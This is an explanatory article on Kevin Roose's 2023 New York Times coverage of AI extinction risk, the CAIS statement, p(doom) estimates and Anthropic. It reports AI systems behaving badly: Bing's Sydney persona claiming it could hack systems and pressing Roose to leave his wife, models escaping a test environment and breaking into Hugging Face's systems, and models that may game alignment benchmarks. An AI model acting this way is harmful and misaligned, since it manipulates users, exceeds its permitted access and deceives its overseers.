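# Kevin Roose's 2023 New York Times Reporting on AI Extinction Risk and AI Safety Labs

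## Kevin Roose and AI risk before May 2023

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who was a technology columnist at The New York Times from 2017 to 2026. In 2023 he wrote several articles that took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, when most newspaper readers had known of chatbots for only a few months. The first of the three most important appeared on 30 May and covered the CAIS statement, a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published that day. On 11 July he published a profile of Anthropic, an AI company where many employees feared the technology they were building. In November he wrote a column about the board crisis at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which the directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned days later.

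Extinction risk, or existential risk, is the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. The term includes a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

Roose came to the subject from general technology reporting. Before joining the Times, he was a columnist at New York magazine and hosted a documentary television series, *Real Future* (Roush, 2026, *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*). In 2023 he also co-hosted the Times podcast Hard Fork with Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. He left the paper in August 2026. His website now lists him as a contributing writer at The Atlantic and co-host, with Newton, of Machine Gods, a podcast about AI. His book *The AGI Chronicles*, published in October 2026, draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.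 Some of his comments about 2023 date from years later, when he covered only AI, so his remarks from 2023 deserve more weight.

### The Bing conversation

In early February 2023 Microsoft invited reporters to its campus near Seattle to see a new version of its Bing search engine that included a chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released under its own name. On the night of 14 February Roose spent about two hours typing to it, a conversation he later recounted to Longview Investigations, the makers of a podcast series on the history of AI. He had read that users could draw out a persona named Sydney, the product's internal code name, so he asked about that and then about its "shadow self", a Jungian term for the side of a personality that a person keeps hidden. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be alive and that it could hack into any system on the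 internet. Later it wrote that it loved him, that he was unhappy in his marriage and that he should leave his wife, and it returned to the subject of love when he tried to change it. The Times published his column, "A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled", on 16 February, along with a transcript of some 10,000 words.

A week or so earlier, Roose had been so taken with the new Bing that he announced he was making it his default search engine. About a month after the column, he told the Next Big Idea Club that the reversal was "one of the biggest changes of opinion I've had in my career". He was answering a question about Bing and was referring to his opinion of that product. In the column itself he went somewhat further, writing that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. He now worried that they would learn to influence their users,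 sometimes toward destructive acts, and might eventually become able to do dangerous things themselves.

Roose was most troubled by a phone call in which nobody at Microsoft could tell him why its chatbot had behaved this way. He told Longview Investigations that this "freaked me out more than the conversation itself", and he had made the same complaint earlier in the Next Big Idea Club interview. Microsoft's inability to explain the behavior also connects the episode to AI safety. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values their makers intend, and Roose thinks Sydney was the first misaligned AI that many people had seen or heard of. Microsoft plainly had not intended its search engine to try to break up marriages. Its engineers could not trace the behavior to a faulty line of code, because a language model's behavior comes from patterns it has learned from enormous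 amounts of text, and its makers can inspect those patterns only in part.

Roose himself offered a less alarming explanation, that the chatbot was responding to his question about its shadow self. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) revisits the chat log and compares such exchanges to improvised theater. The comparison explains the dark tone well, but it does less to explain why the chatbot kept returning to love after Roose tried to change the subject, and it does not make Microsoft's silence less worrying. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* reports that the chatbot also compared another technology reporter, Matt O'Brien, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

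Roose does not describe a change of mind about extinction in any of these accounts. The dangers he discussed in March 2023 were more immediate. He said AI could disrupt society even if it never improved beyond its current level, and he asked his interviewer to imagine a chatbot like Sydney egging on someone who was lonely, depressed or violent. He also doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of tasks, was "the threshold that a lot of people seem to believe it is". People differ widely on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Roose expected the number of fields in which people beat machines to keep shrinking, with no single day on which the world would discover that AGI had arrived. He thought it was too late to agree not to build it.

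Roose's language was sharper later. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), he says, "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths". But this describes the character of AI systems and gives no probability that they will kill anyone. So although Roose had had one bad night himself, when he began writing about extinction in May 2023 he was mainly a reporter looking into other people's fear.

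### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It reached millions of users within days, and Google declared an internal "code red" to get a competitor out. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. It passed the bar exam at the 90th percentile and scored 1410 on the SAT, 150 points more than its predecessor, according to test results that BigDATAwire (2023) collected from that week's press. Roose's column about it, "GPT-4 Is Exciting and Scary", appeared the day after the release.

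On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the labs refused. The labs would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. No leading lab paused. The letter is hard to use as evidence of what experts feared, because it listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilization, and a person could have signed it over any one of these.

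Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google was easier to interpret. Hinton had done much of the founding work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. On 1 May, Roose's colleague Cade Metz reported in the Times that Hinton had left the company so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton told Longview Investigations that he used to think general intelligence was about 50 years away, and that he came to see his life's work as an existential threat in early 2023, while still at Google.

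Hinton's reason was technical. A neural network stores what it has learned as the strengths of the connections between its units. A company can run many copies of one network on different machines, let each copy learn something different, and then merge the changes so that every copy has what the others learned. Hinton estimated that the copies can share billions of bits this way, while two people talking share a few bits a second. He concluded that digital intelligence would eventually surpass human intelligence. His argument was about capability, and he admitted that there was too little research on whether people could live alongside something smarter than themselves.

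Bengio changed his view in the same months. He had read early papers on AI safety years before but had not taken them seriously, which he now blames on motivated cognition, the habit of avoiding thoughts that would make one's own work look bad. ChatGPT led him to ask how far off human-level AI was and what would happen then, and he found that he had no answer. By their own accounts, both men changed their minds because of how good the systems had become, not because an experiment had demonstrated loss of control.

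Altman expressed a similar worry in Washington on 16 May. He told a Senate committee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked the senators to regulate companies like his. The senators were delighted, and Altman's biographer, Keach Hagey, told Longview Investigations that she had never seen anything like it.

Altman's company, OpenAI, was one of three that led the field. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and by 2023 had billions of dollars from Microsoft. Google formed Google DeepMind that April by merging its two main AI research groups. Anthropic, the youngest and smallest, was founded by a group who had left OpenAI in 2021. Leaders of all three had talked about catastrophic risk well before ChatGPT, and NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) highlights his book's point that technology billionaires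 had been fighting over it for a decade or more. Many of the others who took up the problem early belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Roose would encounter the movement in his reporting on Anthropic and again in his reporting on OpenAI.

Newcomers to this debate also had to learn its slang. A doomer is someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a serious possibility. The term is often mocking, and the Times used a form of it in the headline of its Anthropic profile. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. People usually give the number without saying what counts as a catastrophe or by when, so two people who both say 10% may be predicting different things. Estimates also vary widely. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that has warned about AI for many years, told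 Longview Investigations that experts were arguing over whether the chance "that this kills us all" was nearer 95% or 10%.

### The 2023 articles

Roose's main written pieces on AI risk that year were these, all in the Times:

| Date (2023) | Title | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | "A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled" | Column | His two hours with Sydney, and why influence over users now worried him more than errors |
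| 15 March | "GPT-4 Is Exciting and Scary" | Column | First impressions of GPT-4, and a warning about risks that nobody has foreseen |
| 30 May | "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn" | News report | The CAIS statement and the people who signed it |
| 30 May | "Why an Octopus-like Creature Has Come to Symbolize the State of A.I." | Column | The "Shoggoth" meme and its meaning to AI workers |
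| 11 July | "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism" | Reported feature | Anthropic and the fears of its staff |
| 22 November | "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now" | Column | Who won at OpenAI when Altman came back |
| 6 December | "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric" | Column | p(doom) and the people who quote it |

Roose's Shoggoth column came out on the same day as the extinction report. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft. In the meme, the monster stands for the raw language model, and its small smiley-face mask stands for the later training that makes the model's replies polite. Farrell and Shalizi, in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, repeat Roose's anecdote that a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth" after the Sydney column. Roose liked the image because it reflected the odd fact that many people who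 build these systems are mystified by them. He had made the same complaint about Microsoft and now extended it to the whole industry. Farrell and Shalizi were less impressed by the novelty of language models, because they think the models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older.

How to read each piece depends on its form. A Times technology columnist works for the news side of the paper, which is separate from the opinion section, and so can write a straight report one week and an argument the next. In a news report, Roose could choose whom to quote and how much context to add, but he had to leave it to others to say whether AI might kill everyone. A reported feature also let him write in the first person, decide which scenes and remarks represented the company as a whole, and tell readers his impressions. The purpose of a column is to interpret the facts. They still have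 to be right, but another columnist might draw a different conclusion from them.

Roose told the interview podcast Longform in 2023 that print pieces "feel so permanent, they feel so definitive", whereas on a podcast he could say that he did not know what to make of something and return to it a month later. He could do that on Hard Fork, where he and Newton interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in July 2023.

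The three main pieces also differ in their evidence. The May report relied on a one-sentence statement and the names of people who publicly endorsed it. The July profile drew on weeks of observation and interviews inside Anthropic, which had chosen to give Roose access. He had no comparable access for the November column. OpenAI's directors had made their decision in private and explained very little of it, so he had to infer from the outcome what the fight had been about.

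## What experts said they believed: the May 2023 extinction-risk statement

The CAIS statement is one sentence of 22 words. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", and they put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose covered it the day it came out in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including the heads of the three leading labs: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also signed. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed by that day.

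Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, told Roose that the letter was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their worries only in private. He said that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, which gives a similar reason for publishing it: people find it hard to speak up about the most severe risks. Hendrycks kept the text short so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers or what to do about them could all sign. He said that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

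The center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the labs, where some employees signed it. Nobody published a count of the people who saw it and declined to sign, so the 350 signatures are weak evidence of how common the view was.

Roose gave the sceptics one short paragraph and named none of them in it. Some, he wrote, think AI is still too immature to threaten humanity's existence and worry more about biased and incorrect answers. His next paragraph covered people who think AI is improving very fast. He mentioned LeCun only in a parenthesis, without giving LeCun's reasons. Earlier in the article, Roose raised a sharper doubt himself. He wrote that some people believe AI could disrupt whole societies within a few years, but that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". He also pointed out how odd it was for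 executives to call a technology gravely dangerous while racing their competitors to build it.

### What a signature can show

Signing the May 2023 statement showed that a person would publicly endorse reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. This mattered because it was still easy to assume that only outsiders and eccentrics feared that risk. The signers included Hinton and the heads of the three leading labs, and anyone could now hold the executives to what they had signed.

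A signature on the statement doesn't show what the signer thinks will happen. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) that the Center for AI Safety sorted the dangers of AI into eight categories, ranging from AI-designed chemical weapons and personalized disinformation to machines that people can no longer control. Signers could have had different dangers in mind, such as terrorists using a chatbot or a superintelligence pursuing its own goals.

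The statement does not give a probability of extinction. By December 2023 Hendrycks put the chance of catastrophe above 80%. Altman gave no number in 2025 and said only that the chance was "big enough to take seriously". Both could sign it because a small chance of extinction might deserve as much attention as a large one.

The sentence also doesn't propose any policies. Roose reported that Altman favored requiring makers of the largest models to get a government license and creating an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Other signers had not agreed to these proposals.

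The pause letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month halt. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but few of them worked at the leading labs, and no executives of the major companies signed. Two months later, three chief executives signed a statement that mentioned extinction but didn't ask them to stop any work. The two texts had different organizers and timing, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the executives were more willing to name the danger than to give something up because of it.

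### Probabilities of doom

Roose returned to the missing probabilities on 6 December in "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", an article about p(doom). The term probably goes back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discussed AI risk early on. It spread well beyond the forum in 2023, after GPT-4 came out.

Estimates circulating by the end of that year included 10 to 25% from Amodei, about 15% from Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and 5 to 50% from Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November. Roose has put his own estimate at 5 to 15%, and Newton, his podcast co-host, puts his at 5%.

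Some well-known estimates come with enough detail to show how far their meanings differ:

| Person | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | April 2023 | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | About 20% | Human extinction as a result of building powerful AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic", whether AI or people turn the technology against humanity |
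| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wiping us out, which he thinks less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | Over 50% | Existential catastrophe, on his own impression alone |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20% | The same, after taking other people's views into account |
| Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
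| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | October 2026 | 50% | Doom, if someone builds superintelligence |

Christiano's p(doom) falls by more than half if "doom" means that everyone dies. Hinton gives two figures, depending on how much he defers to less worried colleagues, and a newspaper that prints only one can make him sound either desperate or fairly moderate. Irving's estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives, so someone could agree with him and still give a low p(doom) for this century. Hubinger's estimate is unusual in specifying both an outcome and a deadline.

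Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean almost anything. Roose's column treats p(doom) more as a way for people to signal that they have thought seriously about AI than as a measurement. That seems about right, since a p(doom) of 20% is poor evidence of the actual risk, though it is good evidence that the person giving it is worried.

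In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in top AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analyzed 2,778 responses in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future AI advances would lead to human extinction, or to similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 14.4%.

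AI Impacts asked about the danger in four ways to see whether the wording affected the answers, and it did somewhat. According to DailyAI, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

This survey is much better evidence than the CAIS statement for Hendrycks's claim that more than a handful of people were worried. A third to a half of the researchers who answered could loosely be called doomers. But researchers who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply, and skill at building AI systems does not make anyone good at predicting the next century, for which nobody has a track record. The survey shows what researchers believed, which is also all Roose claimed to report.

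AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeats most of its questions from earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022, so the answers can be compared over time. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its methods *FAQ* still listed those results as "coming soon". The published figures therefore predate nearly all the developments that make AI alarming or impressive in late 2026.

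### Are the warnings marketing?

The CAIS statement drew suspicion the day it appeared. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz remarked that the center's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had already tried the tactic of asking for rules and then helping to write them. The Los Angeles Times asked the center who funded it and got no immediate answer. The newspaper also cited a March column in which Brian Merchant argued that, for a man in Altman's position, apocalyptic talk "serves your marketing strategy", because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and customers pay for power. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* made a similar argument.

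Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made the fullest version of the case in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a June 2026 guest essay for the Times's opinion section. He defines doom trolling as solemnly describing the harms one's products will cause while acting helpless to prevent them. He argues that either the companies believe what they say, in which case they should stop work at once and lobby to make their rivals stop too, or they don't, and are frightening millions of people to raise a share price, attract engineers or burden smaller competitors with regulation. He finds both possibilities "monstrous". He observes that Ford would never announce that its trucks might start bursting into flames and then keep making them because automotive progress was inevitable.

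One reply is that the lab founders' fear is genuine. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay from the newsletter Obsolete, cites as evidence private conversations and the founders' old statements, some made before they had anything to sell. Much richer companies have also mostly declined to use extinction risk as the supposed sales pitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, although the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the CAIS statement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has dismissed the idea of extinction for years. Hinton had given up a job at Google to speak freely.

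The essay also points out that the technology industry broadly opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, which is strange for companies that supposedly want regulation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that asks for rules in general and then fights a particular bill is doing roughly what Merchant would expect.

Newport's dilemma is harder to answer, but it leaves out the many people in the labs who think the danger is real and that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. Newport knows this argument and rejects it. He writes that when American biotech companies worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, they lobbied for limits rather than racing to clone humans before China did. That is a serious criticism of how AI companies behave, but it has little bearing on whether they are right about the danger, since a self-serving warning can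 still be true.

Later events also weakened one of Newport's examples. He suggested that Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold a model because of its hacking skills may have been a publicity stunt. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, AI systems with dangerous hacking skills were real. But such an incident is still far less serious than extinction, and people remain suspicious of the larger claim. Axios reported that when Hubinger published his estimate in September, many readers took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

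### Do they distract from present harms?

Other critics accept that the warnings are sincere but argue that public attention to extinction takes attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

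Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more in every condition. The researchers were hardly advocates of the extinction view. Hoes announced the paper on social media with a reference to "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes that phrase with some annoyance before accepting the finding. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present problems.

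The result refutes the simplest form of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of fear and one worry pushes out another. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey also worried about both kinds of risk, and 86% of them were concerned about deep fakes. But reading a few headlines in an online survey is weaker exposure than months of news coverage. Critics could also accept everything Hoes and Gilardi found and still object that legislatures have limited days in session and newspapers have limited reporters.

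Talk of extinction may also do little to move the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to picture exponential growth. Based partly on message tests with 1,063 respondents, they conclude that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, the CAIS statement may have mattered more to people inside the industry than to readers of Roose's report.

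### The employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, about a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published their own statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported more than 1,100 signers that day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

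The signers describe a mechanism, which the 2023 sentence did not. They write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. The request is more specific than anything in the CAIS statement and milder than the pause letter's, and this time lab employees signed in large numbers.

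The open letter from frontier lab employees does not use the word "extinction." Soares, who thinks the danger is extreme, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but complained that it understated the risk. If experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, he argued, the authorities would close it, and no engineer would open a joint statement by praising its effect on commuting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes this criticism and partly agrees with it, but defends the vagueness because a blunter text would have lost signatures. Hendrycks had also given up content for signatures in 2023, when he kept the word "extinction" but left out any remedy.

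The signers were still a small minority of the workforce. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn's employee numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

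Unlike the bare list of 2023, the statement covered in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* came with comments from many signers, who disagreed a good deal. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, preferred that the labs design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

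## What weeks inside a company showed: the July 2023 Anthropic profile

Six weeks after the CAIS statement came out, Roose published *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (2023), a much closer look at people who took the statement's warning seriously. Anthropic had invited him to its San Francisco headquarters a few months after his conversation with Bing, while it was preparing to release a chatbot called Claude 2. He spent several weeks there, interviewing executives, talking to engineers and sitting in on product meetings. The invitation matters for judging his account because Anthropic chose a columnist who had already said publicly that a chatbot had frightened him.

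Roose wrote that Anthropic's employees "were more interested in scaring me" than in giving the optimistic pitch he had expected, about chatbots that tutor students and help scientists cure diseases.

### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic had 160 employees and had raised more than $1 billion from investors including Google and Salesforce. Roose called dread "a dominant theme" there, though not every conversation was about the end of the world. One worker told him he often had trouble falling asleep because of AI. Another, over lunch, put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within the next decade at 20%. Some employees compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb.

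Anthropic built a version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but kept it from the public because employees feared misuse. Claude 2 was later delayed, partly because the company's red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave before outsiders do, kept finding new ways it could be dangerous.

Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told Roose that "some of us" thought AGI was maybe five to ten years away. He defined it as systems "genuinely as capable as a college-educated person", a lower bar than many people set. Kaplan said the company's gloom was unplanned. Many employees joined sceptical of long-term dangers and began to worry when they saw how fast the models were improving. Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds for much the same reason.

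The founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they thought it had become too commercial. Dario Amodei had led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had overseen policy and safety. Several co-founders had worked on scaling laws, mathematical relationships that let researchers predict a model's capability from the amount of data and computing power used to train it. If more of both reliably made models smarter, somebody would eventually build a dangerous one. The founders first considered doing safety research on other companies' models, but decided they needed powerful models of their own, which would require hundreds of millions of dollars for processors. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a legal form they believed would let them pursue social responsibility as well as profit.

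Much of Anthropic's early money came from effective altruists. Roose names two technology founders among them, Jaan Tallinn, who helped start Skype, and Facebook's Dustin Moskovitz. Sam Bankman-Fried invested more than $500 million before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed; he was awaiting trial for fraud when the article appeared. The company also had close personal ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei was married to Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization funded mostly by Moskovitz. One of Open Philanthropy's senior program officers sat on Anthropic's board. Both Amodeis rejected the effective altruist label but said they sympathized with some of the ideas.

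### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's main technical claim to safety was Constitutional AI, a way of training a model with AI feedback guided by a written list of principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (2022). Developers at the time usually paid people to compare pairs of answers and then trained the model to produce the kind that people preferred. Anthropic's researchers kept human judges for helpfulness but replaced them with an AI for harmlessness. They proceeded as follows:

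1. They took a model that already tried to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.
2. They showed the model its own answer along with a principle drawn at random from the list, asked it to criticize the answer in light of that principle, and then asked it to rewrite the answer. They repeated this several times.
3. They trained a second model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
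4. They had this new model write two answers to each harmful prompt, and asked an AI judge which answer fitted a randomly chosen principle better.
5. They used these choices, together with the human choices about helpfulness, to train a scoring model. Then they adjusted the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, until it produced answers that scored well.

Roose summarized this as a model that receives a constitution and a second model that checks and corrects it. That is a fair newspaper summary of the last two steps, but it leaves out the self-criticism, and a reader could easily picture a second AI monitoring Claude's conversations with customers. The method works during training, so the principles have already shaped the model by the time a customer types a question.

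In comparisons run by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human feedback alone. That is decent evidence about how a chatbot answers rude or dangerous questions, but not much evidence about whether a much more capable system would stay under control. Roose called the method clever but admitted that he had "no clue if it works" and could not tell whether Claude was as safe as Anthropic claimed. In his own tests, Claude performed roughly as well as its rivals and had slightly stronger guardrails.

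He also found it dull and preachy, because it lectured him about his morals whenever he tried to bait it. This was probably a side effect of the training method. The researchers had wanted a chatbot that explained its objections instead of dodging the question, and they had found that too much training made its answers harsh or full of stock phrases.

### Building what one fears

Percy Liang, a computer science professor at Stanford, objected to Anthropic's existence. He told Roose that if a developer believes language models carry existential risk, "the only responsible thing to do" is to stop building more advanced ones.

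His conclusion depends on three premises: that advanced models might cause an existential catastrophe, that building another one makes this more likely, and that nobody should make it more likely when they are free to stop. Amodei agrees that the danger is real but disputes that Anthropic adds to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the company was founded on the idea that its existence could lower the total risk. In 2023 he gave Roose three arguments for this.

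Amodei first argued that a lab has to build the most advanced models to understand what they can do and where they are vulnerable. Liang could reply that studying a model does not require selling it, and Anthropic had kept the first Claude private. But the research needed expensive processors, and Anthropic needed investors to pay for them. Amodei also said that if Anthropic never released anything, the models people used would not be the safe ones.

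A later remark by Amodei complicates this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, Claude 2 was of limited use for the research that was supposed to justify building it. Its value lay mostly in helping Anthropic reach the stronger models that would be worth studying, which Liang did not want anyone to build.

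Amodei next argued that "the danger and the solution to the danger are coupled with each other". Claude had to understand language well before it could recognize that it was breaking its own rules. This seems true, but the solution may not arrive as quickly as the danger. A model that understands its rules better may also be better at appearing to follow them. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

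Finally, Amodei asked Roose to imagine that everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, leaving only those who ignored such scruples to build it. Roose found this argument less convincing than the other two. It reminded him of the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun, which he had rejected elsewhere, and it depended on Anthropic's motives staying pure even when safety began to hurt its competitive position. The argument is also weak because it removes every careful developer at once, whereas Liang's advice applies to one at a time. Whether a single company should stay depends on whether it makes its rivals more careful by more than it speeds them up. Amodei now concedes part of this, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

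Roose nonetheless left in a good mood. He had begun to think that "maybe tech could use a little more doomerism", and he asked how many of the previous decade's problems, such as election interference and destructive algorithms, the industry might have avoided if earlier founders had worried this much. He offered no evidence for an answer, and his own article gives a reason to doubt that worry is enough. OpenAI's founders had also worried about AI from the start, but some of their colleagues started Anthropic because they thought commercial aims had displaced that worry.

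### What access could establish

Weeks of conversation with employees are good evidence of their sincerity, because coaching dozens of engineers to sound gloomy is much harder than preparing a chief executive for an interview. Anthropic had also decided to hold back the first Claude before any reporter was there. This evidence counts against the suspicion, which Roose mentions, that labs stoke fear as a marketing tactic. It doesn't rule out that suspicion, since people can sincerely believe something that also helps their employer, and Roose observed that safety had been good for Anthropic's image and had strengthened its executives' influence with regulators.

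Roose also found disagreement that a press release would have left out. Ben Mann, a co-founder, was "actually not too concerned" and expected language models to do far more good than harm. He seemed out of place at first, but Roose found that many of Mann's colleagues held similar views. They worried obsessively about what would happen if powerful AI arrived before alignment was solved, but they thought it could be solved.

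Roose acknowledged in print two limits on what his visit could show. However long he stayed, he could not have learned whether Claude was safe, since it still surprised even Anthropic's researchers, who had full access to the model. He also could not have learned in 2023 what the same people would do in 2026, with far more money at stake.

### The charge of credulity

Several critics think Roose is too close to the companies he covers, though their best-known attacks concern other work. In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, criticized a column about building apps with AI coding tools. One of Roose's apps suggests a lunch from a photograph of a fridge. Marcus pointed out that code for such an app already existed online, so the AI may have been repeating its training data. He accused Roose of not asking about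 this, and the Times of not making him consult experts. He also complained that Roose and Newton had let Amodei talk unchallenged on Hard Fork, writing that "it is hard to imagine a friendlier interview", and noted that Newton's boyfriend had recently gone to work for Anthropic.

The sports and culture site Defector has published ruder criticism. *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?* is about Roose's column on the launch of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that talks aloud. Roose had found it telling that OpenAI's employees treated the product like a person during the demonstration. Defector's writer replied that the employees were paid to promote it. *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* starts with a Bluesky post in which Roose said that serious critics of AI cannot deny its usefulness. It then discusses his coverage of cryptocurrency and Bing, and proposes that he simply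 backs whichever rich and powerful people he expects to win.

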